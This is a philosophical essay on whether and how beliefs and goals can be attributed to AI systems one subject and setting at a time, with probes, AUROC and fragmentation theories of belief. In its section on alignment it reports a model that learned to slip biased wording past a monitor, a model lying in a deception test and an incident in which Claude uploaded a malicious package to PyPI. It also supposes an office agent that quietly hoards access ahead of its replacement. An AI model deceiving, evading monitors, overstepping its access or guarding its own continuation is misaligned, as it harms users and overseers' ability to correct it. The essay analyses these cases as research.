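# Attributing goals and beliefs to AI systems one domain at a time

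## What it means to say that an AI system has a goal or a belief

People who build, study and use AI systems often describe them in everyday psychological terms. They say that a chatbot "thinks" the user is writing in Python, or that a coding agent "wants" the tests to pass. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true, and they often treat the dispute as a single question about whether the system has beliefs or goals at all.

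An invented language model, Tern, answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. It gives that answer in English and in French, in a quiz and halfway through a travel plan, and even when the user insists on Sydney. Its other answers about geography are just as consistent, but its answers about ethics are not. It answers yes to both "Is it wrong to break a promise to a friend who has since died?" and "Is it acceptable to break a promise to a friend who has since died?"

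Answering "yes" when asked whether the AI system Tern has beliefs would lead a listener to expect settled views on promises, which Tern's answers don't show, while answering "no" would leave out the most useful fact about Tern, that anyone can rely on its geography. Taken strictly, "Tern has beliefs" is true if Tern has even one belief, so it doesn't predict any particular answer. Most people take it to mean that Tern has beliefs on all kinds of subjects, as a person does, and Tern's knowledge of geography, however good, can't make that true.

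### Four questions in one

Beliefs, goals, desires and intentions are attitudes, meaning states with a content, such as believing that a file is missing. The phrase "has beliefs" conflates four questions about attitudes. Does the system have any? Which ones does it have? In what range of situations does it have each one? And what holds them: the trained network that serves every user, one conversation, or a character that the network plays in that conversation?

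Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. An engineer can work out in detail which answers Tern will stick to, and in which contexts, while treating "belief" as mere shorthand. Two philosophers can agree that something believes Canberra is the capital of Australia but disagree about whether the believer is the network or the conversation. A claim about the whole system, such as "Tern has beliefs", is a global attribution. A content-relative attribution specifies a particular belief and the situations it covers, such as "Tern believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, over all the ways of asking listed above". It leaves open what Tern believes about anything else.

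Philosophers have not always recorded the range of situations in which an attitude affects what someone says and does. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, revives a format that David Lewis proposed in 1974 for recording what a person believes and desires. Each entry gives the person, the attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence expressing the content, but not the range. This omission seldom matters for people, since someone who believes the bridge is out will normally both say so and drive around it, but for Tern the range is the main thing worth recording.

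A "domain" can be a subject, a setting or a pairing of the two. The subject is what a belief or goal is about, such as chemistry or the user's health. The setting is the kind of situation in which it affects what the system does, such as answering a quiz or running code as an agent (a model that software lets act, step after step, through tools). Suppose a model answers every exam question about mixing bleach with ammonia correctly, but then, as an agent in charge of a cleaning schedule, sends both into the same tank. Only the setting has changed. Saying that this model "has true beliefs about chemistry" fits its exam answers but would lead readers to expect, wrongly, that the agent would keep the two chemicals apart. Describing Tern requires specifying both subject and setting, because a change of wording, which is a change of setting, upsets its verdicts on one subject but not on another.

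Real models show the split too. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the model gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze, with a key to collect and a locked door between the agent and its goal. They recorded its moves and, in separate runs, asked it directly about the same positions. In three failures chosen as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. Three selected cases can't establish how often this happens, but in each one the model's report did not govern its move, even though both concerned the same wall.

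### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a text, called the prompt, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the activations for "it" can come to reflect that "it" means the class. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step then picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the network runs again.

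A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, and its activations exist only for the text it is processing. So when the same model behaves differently in two conversations, the difference comes from the prompts or from random sampling. This randomness matters when testing for beliefs because each answer is only one sample, and a stable belief should show up across many.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights using a large body of text, often trillions of words, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further using sample conversations, human rankings of answers and, for the strongest recent models, practice at writing out reasoning before answering.

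This history does not by itself show what a model can do or what its goals are. Some people infer that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it ignores post-training and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system learned to do. Others take the training objective to be the model's goal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare the goal "reduce training loss" (the error that training drives down) with an animal's supposed goal of maximising its genetic fitness. Evolution selected for fitness, but that doesn't mean a fox looking for food is thinking about fitness.

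Chalmers applies the older distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes to neural networks. A dispositional belief persists even when it isn't active, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Its counterpart in a network would lie in the weights. An occurrent attitude is active at the moment, as when someone judges that France has won more medals than Australia, and its counterpart would lie in the activations. All conversations share the same weights, but each has its own activations. This is one reason Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, can entertain the idea that every session is a separate agent.

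### What would make an attribution true

An attitude such as a belief or a goal has two parts, a content and a stance towards it. Chalmers points out that believing a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal, though the content is the same. Finding which concepts are active inside a network is not enough to identify an attitude either, since "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a system representing "kill humans" and in one representing "don't kill humans". Beliefs and goals are also hard to attribute separately, because each can be defined in terms of the other. On a definition that Goldstein and Levinstein take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true.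 With animals, an observer can start from reasonable guesses about what they want, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models both the beliefs and the goals are unknown, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

The intentional stance, which Dennett (1981) describes in *True Believers*, is a method of prediction. The predictor treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The alternatives are to calculate its behavior from physics or to assume it will work as designed, as people do when they predict an alarm clock from its dial without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In Dennett's example, a woman answers the telephone, repeats that the caller is coming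 home early with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out with a bottle in a bag. A Martian who knows only physics would have to trace an enormous number of interactions to make the same prediction. People can use the stance without committing themselves to a theory of belief. For example, an electrician advising Dennett on how to protect a water pump explained that lightning "wants" the best way to ground.

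Interpretationism turns the method into a definition, so that a system has an attitude if and only if attributing it predicts the system's behaviour well enough. Dennett's own standard is that the behaviour be "reliably and voluminously" predictable in this way. This standard is meant to exclude his example of a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. That description fits the lectern but doesn't improve our predictions, because everyone already knew that it would stay put. The evidence that counts is behaviour, and the more varied the better. Any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts and explains qualifies, "whatever its innards", as Dennett put it in his later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). An observer may choose whether to adopt the stance, but not how well it works,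 so Dennett regards belief as an objective matter. He also accepts that when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. Tern's views on promises look like such a case, unlike its views on capitals.

Representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is stricter. It holds that a system has an attitude only if it has an internal state that carries the attitude's content and plays the right causal role. Evidence for an attitude must therefore come from the system's internals as well as its behavior. Millière and Buckner say that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a frog's fly detector responds to bees as well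 as flies, a theory has to explain why responding to a bee is a mistake, and most theories appeal to what evolution or training selected the state to detect.

The two accounts can disagree about Tern. Suppose researchers looked inside and found a state that marked promise-breaking as wrong under either wording, along with a habit of saying yes that overrode it. A representationalist might then credit Tern with a moral belief that its answers don't reflect. An interpretationist would reply that "Tern says yes to moral questions" already predicts every answer and that the extra belief predicts nothing. But a state with no effect on behaviour also fails the representationalist's causal test, and if the state does have an effect, the interpretationist has more behaviour to explain. Much of the dispute then depends on how much of Tern's behaviour researchers have examined. Goldstein and Levinstein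 expect the representationalist's task to be easier, because researchers can inspect every activation in a language model, though they count unstable behaviour as a problem on both views.

### Probes and AUROC

The usual tool for examining a model's internals is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the model's activations. They collect activations for inputs whose property they already know, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. In a well-known case, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss at length, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes on its activations still classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

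That result alone doesn't show that the network uses information about the board. The activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. So the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, and the network began to output moves that suited the altered board. This showed that the network used the board information the probe had found.

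Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a true sentence, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, such as a false sentence. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the cases backwards. For example, if a probe scores three true sentences at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.8 and 0.3, the true sentence scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

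AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks claims, which matters when comparing subjects. A probe could rank geography claims perfectly with scores on both sides of 0.5, and rank ethics claims perfectly with every score under 0.3. Both AUROCs would be 1, but with 0.5 as the cut-off for "true", the probe would classify every ethics claim as false.

### Why alignment research uses these words

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and it defines the main dangers in terms of beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They define scheming as strategic deception used to defeat safety tests and controls. Bluffing in poker is strategic deception because the bluff depends on how the player expects the opponent to interpret it, but a stick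 insect fools predators without strategically deceiving them.

Actual models are harder to classify than the insect or the poker player. Smith and colleagues discuss one that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. We can't tell from the summaries whether it was planning to hide something from the monitor or had picked up a reflex. In a prompt from MASK, a test of lying, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, which would count as dishonest under the test's rules. But its reply also described the agent's ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a short story would. If the model took the exchange for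 fiction, it is unclear whom, if anyone, it was lying to.

Checking whether a model is honest also requires some way of finding out what it believes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have, says that a truthful Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" (quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that categories such as deception and sycophancy are useful only if researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and predict its actions from them, and that MASK assumes the beliefs can be elicited.

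Sometimes the relevant belief is about whether the setting is real. Anthropic reviewed a group of cybersecurity incidents and found that Claude often ignored or misread signs that it was connected to the real internet. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. A model that attacks because it believes the target is simulated needs a different fix from one that attacks despite believing the target is real, even though both could leave identical commands in the log.

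## The case for a general answer about the whole system

Some philosophers would begin by asking whether Tern has beliefs, even though asking what it believes about capital cities gets a better answer. They think nobody can credit Tern with a belief about Canberra without taking a position on what else it believes and what it wants. If they are right, the claim about Canberra depends on a much larger claim about Tern, which needs to be defended first.

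### One belief brings others with it

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained actions by pairing a desire with a belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. A person flips a light switch because they want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on. The belief by itself isn't enough to predict what they will do, because a person who wants the room dark will leave the switch alone. Stalnaker's definitions make this dependence part of the meaning of both words by explaining belief through desire and desire through belief. Goldstein and Levinstein call this mutual dependence a "package deal". For an interpretationist, a system with no desires therefore has no beliefs, however much information it stores.

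Davidson thought that having even one belief requires a much larger set of other beliefs. The blog Notes from the Wired retells his example of a person who believes that a cat went up a tree. The person can believe this only if they also have many other beliefs, including beliefs about what cats look like and whether they climb, and that trees grow and need water. A dog without those beliefs about trees may be keeping track of something, but there is no reason to say its belief is about a tree.

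Davidson's picture of interpretation works the same way. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language can't tell what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. So the interpreter has to work out both together, starting by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and consistent. The interpreter then judges the result by how well it fits everything the speaker says and does.

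This gives an argument for settling the general question first:

1. A system has a given belief only if it also has desires and many other beliefs that fit with it.
2. Only the system's behaviour as a whole can show whether it has them.
3. So anyone who credits a system with one belief must first establish that its behaviour as a whole is that of a believer.

Alan Turing proposed that a computer thinks if an interpreter can't tell its answers from a person's. Davidson thought this test inadequate, as Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Good answers are evidence that the machine has the grammar right, but an interpreter who sees only the answers can't see what in the world causes them, and so has no reason to think that the machine means anything. This objection applies to every subject at once, so more correct answers about geography would not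 overcome it.

### From a correct answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use the same connections to reach the opposite conclusion. They start from an observation anyone can make, that when a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that if a system reliably gives correct answers to different questions about a topic, it knows about that topic, and it believes whatever it knows. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and anything with an intention has the goal of carrying it out. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, and call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

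Cappelen and Dever offer these links as strong evidence, and stay neutral on whether any of them is part of the definition of belief or knowledge. An imaginary machine that gives all the right answers without having a mind therefore doesn't refute them, just as the bare possibility that a man found holding a knife over a corpse is innocent doesn't clear him. They also object to accepting that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain while denying that it knew the answer. Teachers infer knowledge from answers whenever they set a test. Without that inference, they argue, a correct answer looks like a fluke, and it is unclear why anyone should rely on Claude for the next one. They don't accept mistakes as proof that a mind is missing, because small children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have minds.

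Much of this is persuasive, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the thesis. The step from answers to knowledge is limited to "a topic". The later steps go from one kind of attitude to another, such as from knowledge to belief or from action to intention, but never from one subject to another. If we apply the argument to Tern, we can conclude from its answers that it knows some geography, believes what it knows and has at least the goal of answering, but we can conclude nothing about promises. Even Cappelen and Dever's own example stays within one subject, since after Claude's answer about Madrid they expect further correct answers about geography. They also allow that language models might reason well in areas where people reason badly, and badly where people reason well. Their general yes therefore means only that the system has some beliefs and some goals, and leaves open which ones.

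### Whether the package has to include everything

The package argument has a similar gap. Each of a system's beliefs may depend on many others, but it doesn't follow that they all depend on one another. To believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, Tern plausibly has to believe that Australia is a country, that a capital is where the government sits, and that Sydney is a different city. It also needs something like a desire to answer correctly, but none of this requires a settled view about promises to the dead.

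Stalnaker's wording offers some support for a stricter reading. He defines belief by how someone is disposed to act if the belief is true "together with one's other beliefs", without limiting which others. Read literally, this includes everything the system believes. But Tern says "Canberra" whatever it believes about promises, so including those beliefs changes none of the behaviour that its belief about Canberra explains. Philosophers who think one mind can hold separate bodies of belief, each active in different situations, would add a limit to the definition.

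Davidson himself didn't think a mind had to be fully unified. He wanted to explain self-deception, in which a person seems to believe something and disbelieve it at the same time. In Cavell's account of Davidson's solution, accepting a contradiction differs from accepting each of two contradictory claims while keeping them apart. People can keep them apart because the mind contains "semi-independent structures" of interlocking beliefs, desires, emotions and memories. A desire in one structure can then cause a belief in another without being a reason for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson compared this to what can happen between two people. A gardener who wants a neighbour to come into the garden grows a beautiful flower, and the neighbour develops a craving to see it. The gardener's desire caused the craving, but it isn't the neighbour's reason for wanting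 to look.

Masako Ota (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?* (roughly, "How are irrational beliefs explained?"), objects that a divided mind seems inconsistent with holism, the doctrine that attitudes depend on one another for their content. This is a serious problem if every attitude depends on every other. It is a much smaller one if each attitude depends only on many others, which is all that the example of the cat and the tree supports, because one mind could then contain several large networks of attitudes. But two conflicting beliefs about the same promise must share whatever makes them about that promise, which limits how separate the divisions can be. Davidson also introduced the divisions to explain lapses in minds that were otherwise largely consistent, so his account gives little help to anyone who wants to describe a system as made up entirely of divisions.

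Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use an invented professor called Lu to explain how consistent an interpretationist would require a system to be before attributing beliefs to it. Suppose a language model states, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing that belief to the model can still be useful, because it predicts that the model will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would at some point stop explaining them. An interpretationist would deny that the model had any beliefs at all only if its answers to every question about everything were that inconsistent.

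The package argument does rule out Tern having a belief about Canberra and nothing else, since Tern would also need connected beliefs about geography and a goal to go with them. Jerry Fodor, who opposed holism partly to defend a scientific approach to the mind, would have disputed even that. But an observer can establish that Tern has those beliefs and that goal by studying how it handles geography, without first reaching a conclusion about its ethics or about Tern as a whole.

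### Four standards for a belief inside the network

Another approach to the general question starts with a model's internals. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the usual ways of getting people to report their beliefs honestly fail with large language models. An experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. The paper proposes looking inside the model for a way of tagging sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and sets four standards that such a tag should meet before anyone treats it as a belief.

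*Accuracy* means that the tags mostly match the facts on questions where researchers expect the model to be right. If the tags express degrees of confidence, researchers should score them with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting their real confidence. The Brier score, for example, squares the gap between the confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so a confidence of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy in every subject. They draw a comparison with someone interpreting an unknown language, who starts with sentences about whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later.

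*Coherence* means that the tags follow the rules of logic and don't depend on wording. A model with 0.8 confidence that Paris is in France should have 0.2 confidence that it isn't. It should be no more confident in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" than in either half, and swapping the halves should change nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein had already found why accuracy alone is not enough. They tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect truth, adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected some property that coincided with truth only in simple sentences.

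*Use* means that the model relies on the tag, along with other information, to determine its output. Researchers can test this by altering the model's activations. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. The researchers then push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and ask again. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

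*Uniformity* means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so one decoding method works for all of them. Each claim's activations are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the simplest probes use a direction in that space along which true claims lie further than false ones. If the direction that separates true from false claims about cities also separates them for plants, uniformity is high. If the direction for plants is at right angles to the one for cities, a probe trained on cities will rank claims about plants roughly at chance, with an AUROC near 0.5. If the two directions are opposite, the probe will tend to rank false claims about plants above true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction as a failure of uniformity too, even though the model would represent truth clearly in both subjects.

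Uniformity matters because researchers can train a probe only on claims whose truth they already know, but they most want to read a model's beliefs about claims they can't check. They might want to know whether a model believes that most people gain nothing from multivitamins, or what a model that conducts job interviews actually thought of a candidate. If models represent truth the same way in every domain, researchers can use a probe trained on the locations of cities to answer both questions. Otherwise, they would need settled facts about each new subject before they could read a model's beliefs about it, and disputed subjects lack them.

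The four standards suggest a second argument for thinking about the whole system:

1. An internal state is belief-like to the extent that it shows accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.
2. Uniformity is a matter of how the model represents truth across subjects.
3. So nobody can tell from one subject alone how belief-like the state is.

This argument is sound as a claim about a single, general representation of truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein claim no more than that. They treat all four standards as matters of degree. For uniformity, they expect real models to fall between having one direction for truth in every subject and having no consistent direction even in a narrow one, and they note some weak evidence against a single direction for every subject. They also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it makes the representation useful to the people studying it. Better decoding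 methods might find a common pattern that a simple probe misses. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, they would say it has beliefs in some sense, though it has no single belief-like representation.

If Tern were not uniform across domains, it would therefore still have its belief about Canberra. But researchers would no longer be justified in trusting a probe's results on Tern's ethics because the probe works on Tern's geography.

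### Unstable answers and a steady goal

Goldstein and Levinstein ask the general question and give a divided answer. They think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong. They argue that the models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including that internal states mirror the structure of what they represent. They also reject the view that the models merely memorise, citing a test of Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it played those games just as well as the rest.

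Beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act, and on this point they find the evidence inconclusive. Some of it is encouraging. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents are stronger evidence, since they break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change course when a plan fails. As recently as 2024, Levinstein wrote with Herrmann that language models did no long-term planning, so the evidence on planning has changed quickly.

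Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because users set the agents' goals, because each session starts without memory of the others, and because pretraining, fine-tuning, the operator's instructions and the user's instructions all shape an agent's behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to describe the model as using various means to pursue one end. Even for a representationalist, the case for calling a state a belief is weak if the state guides behaviour under one prompt and not under the next.

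Models' beliefs are more stable on some subjects than on others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 12 instruction-trained models on three subjects. Beliefs about the locations of cities were the most stable for 11 of the 12. Among beliefs that the models held with equal confidence, the less stable ones generally shifted more when someone challenged them in conversation. Stability doesn't guarantee truth, since a false belief can resist all counterevidence. But the objection that "language models are unstable" is also a global claim, and it hides differences between subjects much as "Tern has beliefs" does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* adds that more capable models are generally more predictable from the beliefs one infers, so the objection may also weaken as models improve.

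Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the objection. One is that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that there is a single agent and it is stable. A flatterer who agrees with opposite opinions at two dinners has the same aim at both. A language model might likewise have one goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users to achieve it. Its contradictions would then be evidence that it was lying, not that it lacked beliefs.

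This idea is attractive to anyone who wants a general answer, because one goal would explain everything the model says. Tern is a hard case for it. Saying yes to both questions about promises looks like an effort to please, but Tern also sticks to Canberra when the user insists on Sydney. A defender could say that users prefer correct geography in the long run, but must then specify in advance when pleasing people means agreeing with them and when it means standing firm. Lederman and Mahowald likewise require any attribution to yield predictions in circumstances that can be specified independently. Their example of failure is the claim that an apple falls because it "wants" to reach the ground, since the only way to tell when the apple wants to fall is to watch it drop. A desire to please that fits whatever Tern says has the same defect. The charge of lying also needs some evidence that the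 model holds a belief it doesn't state. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call for more research here, for instance on whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the prompt changes.

### A goal that turns up everywhere

The general question is most useful in practice for AI safety. Many people worry that powerful AI systems will systematically pursue goals that conflict with humanity's, and Goldstein and Levinstein observe that much of this discussion assumes the systems will have goals. If something prevented them from having any, researchers would have to rethink what the danger is. A well-supported finding that a system has no goals at all would be useful because it would cover every setting, including untested ones.

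There is also a safety argument for people who expect the answer to be yes:

1. The gravest danger comes from a goal that a system keeps from one situation to the next.
2. Someone who lists a system's goals one setting at a time can record every effect of such a goal without noticing it.
3. So a safety assessment should start with the goals of the system as a whole.

A hypothetical office agent asks for access to more calendars than it needs when scheduling meetings, leaves its own account with administrator rights when writing code, and protects the money for its own servers when drafting a budget. Each behavior has an innocent explanation within its own domain, so an auditor who reviews the domains separately will see three bad habits. If the auditor reviews them together, they may suspect that the agent is trying to keep its access, and can then predict what it will do when asked to plan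 its own replacement.

The example supports the second premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The auditor was alerted by a comparison across settings, which revealed a specific goal, keeping access. "This agent has the goal of keeping its access, in scheduling, coding and budgeting" is a content-relative attribution with a wide range. "This agent has goals" would not have helped, because its owners already assumed that when they gave it meetings to book. Starting with the system as a whole could even mislead an auditor. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork with no unified set of desires behind them, and that this would weaken the case for saying it has desires at all. An auditor who stopped at that general verdict could miss the one goal that is present in every setting.

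## The case for asking about one belief or goal at a time

The auditor's finding about the office agent names an agent, a goal and three jobs in which the goal shows up. It lacks only a figure for how often the agent acts on the goal. With that added, it has the full form of a content-relative attribution:

*System S holds content p, as a belief or as a goal, over a range of situations R, to reliability r.*

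A system S believes a proposition p over a range of situations R, to reliability r, if, in at least a fraction r of the situations in R where the sensible choice depends on whether p is true, S does what would serve its goals if p were true. S has p as a goal over R, to reliability r, if, in at least a fraction r of the situations in R where S can affect whether p comes about, S does what would bring p about if its beliefs were true. These definitions add a range and a reliability threshold to Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire. A representationalist would also require that an internal state representing p cause this behaviour across R.

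Interpretationism already depends on a range of circumstances and a level of predictive accuracy. As Lederman and Mahowald state the view, a hypothesis about a system's attitudes explains its behaviour well if it is simpler than the alternatives and makes "sufficiently accurate predictions in a sufficiently wide array of counterfactual circumstances". A general theory can leave both uses of "sufficiently" vague, but someone making a claim about a particular model can specify how accurate the predictions must be and over what range of circumstances, so that other people can check the claim.

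For Tern's belief about Canberra, R might cover both languages, both tasks and users who insist the capital is Sydney, and r might be 0.95. Anyone who makes this attribution has to fix R before seeing the answers and commit to predictions about untried combinations, such as a French speaker who insists on Sydney halfway through a travel plan. They also have to attribute to Tern the connected beliefs and the goal that the package argument requires.

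If French questions make up a twentieth of R, Tern could get every one of them wrong and still have a reliability of 0.95 over the whole of R. So a useful attribution either gives a reliability for each part of the range or requires the same reliability in every part.

The attribution doesn't imply that p is true, or that S lacks the belief in settings outside R, which nobody has tested. It also leaves open whether S is the network, the conversation or a character. It doesn't have to be narrow, since R can include every setting anyone could devise.

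### Nassau Street and the railway

Philosophers worked out most of this for people long before language models existed. In the best-known example, from *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis (1982) recalls having once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" Lewis meant to within 20 degrees. A street and a railway that fit the first two descriptions would differ by at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

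Lewis describes his beliefs about Princeton as overlapping fragments that "came into action in different situations". One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so Lewis denies that he ever believed the impossible combination. As soon as he put the fragments together, he came to think that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

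Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs would behave. When asked which way is north, this Lewis points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, but along the track if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railway run parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to both.

Egan argues that recording all this in a single list of beliefs wouldn't help, even if the list were allowed to contain contradictions, because Lewis acts like someone with one sensible map in some places and a different sensible map in others. He never picks directions at random or consults books on strange geometries, as someone might who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and Egan takes up Seth Yalcin's suggestion that it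 is more like an atlas, from which people select different maps at different times.

On Lewis's account, a person believes something if at least one fragment contains or implies it. If a conclusion needs two premises, we can therefore infer that the person believes it only if both premises come from the same fragment. The same caution applies to models. If one test shows that a model treats a chemical as flammable when it answers exam questions, and another shows that it keeps flammable things away from heat when it plans a warehouse, we can't yet conclude that it will keep that chemical away from heat in the warehouse.

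Lewis concedes that we can also legitimately count as a person's beliefs only what is contained in every fragment. By that standard, he believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran. So the answer to "Did Lewis believe that Nassau Street ran east–west?" is yes on one usage and no on the other, though nothing about Lewis differs between them. Saying which belief guided him in which situations removes the disagreement.

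### What information is available, and when

In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker reached a similar picture by defining belief through action. If beliefs are whatever makes sense of a person's dispositions to act, those dispositions could come from several belief states at once, and the person believes something when one of those states entails it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that Stalnaker used this to account in part for why people don't know everything that follows from what they believe. They may hold the premises in different belief states and never put them together.

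Neither Lewis's fragments nor Stalnaker's belief states record when each one is in use. Elga and Rayo (2019) add this in *Fragmentation and information access*, starting with an example about phone books. Hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse" phone books, which listed the same names and numbers as ordinary ones but in order of number. Only the reverse book let a hacker who had a number quickly find the name.

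Memory can work the same way. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. Elga and Rayo represent Jack with an "access table". Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which is a kind of situation where he has to choose what to do, with the information he can immediately use there. For Jack, the row for "given a name, asked for the apartment" contains the fact about 23-H, and the row for "given the apartment, asked for a name" contains nothing relevant. Someone who also knows what Jack wants can use the table to predict what he will do in each condition.

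They argue that any adequate description must include the conditions. If Jack simply either believed or didn't believe that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions or neither. Saying that he acquires the belief only when he hears the name doesn't remove the need for conditions, because something about Jack beforehand must explain why the name brings the answer so easily. If it is a stored memory, the theory still needs a table of conditions to record which questions call that memory up.

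A second case is more like that of models that contradict themselves. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Calling the witness unsure would wrongly predict hesitation. Calling the witness confused is fair but incomplete, because the word also fits another witness Elga and Rayo imagine, who picks beardless men out of line-ups and describes a bearded man to the artist. Both witnesses could be said to believe that the man had a beard and that he didn't, but a detective would need to treat their evidence in opposite ways. Only a table that ties each description to a task distinguishes them.

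The conditions also have to specify the kind of behaviour, not just times and places. Egan adapts from Stalnaker the case of Ron, who can sit in a common room playing expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates advice that will lose them their games. His moves and his advice draw on different beliefs at the same moment, so the circumstances alone don't settle which beliefs to attribute to him. Likewise, when a language model writes a comment and runs a command in a single step, R should specify which of the two the attribution is meant to predict.

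Elga and Rayo don't claim that the rows of a table correspond to parts of the brain. They compare their position with ordinary decision theory, which assigns people degrees of confidence without explaining how the brain produces them. They point out that in a bar full of alien species, one might want to say that two drinkers with entirely different brains have the same information when ordering. This neutrality is convenient for anyone comparing a model with a person, or two models with different designs. It also somewhat weakens an objection in Norby's *Against fragmentation*, which argues that talk of fragments makes theories of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory. A table can be useful even if fragments aren't real components of a mind, as long as it predicts more than the information needed to write it down.

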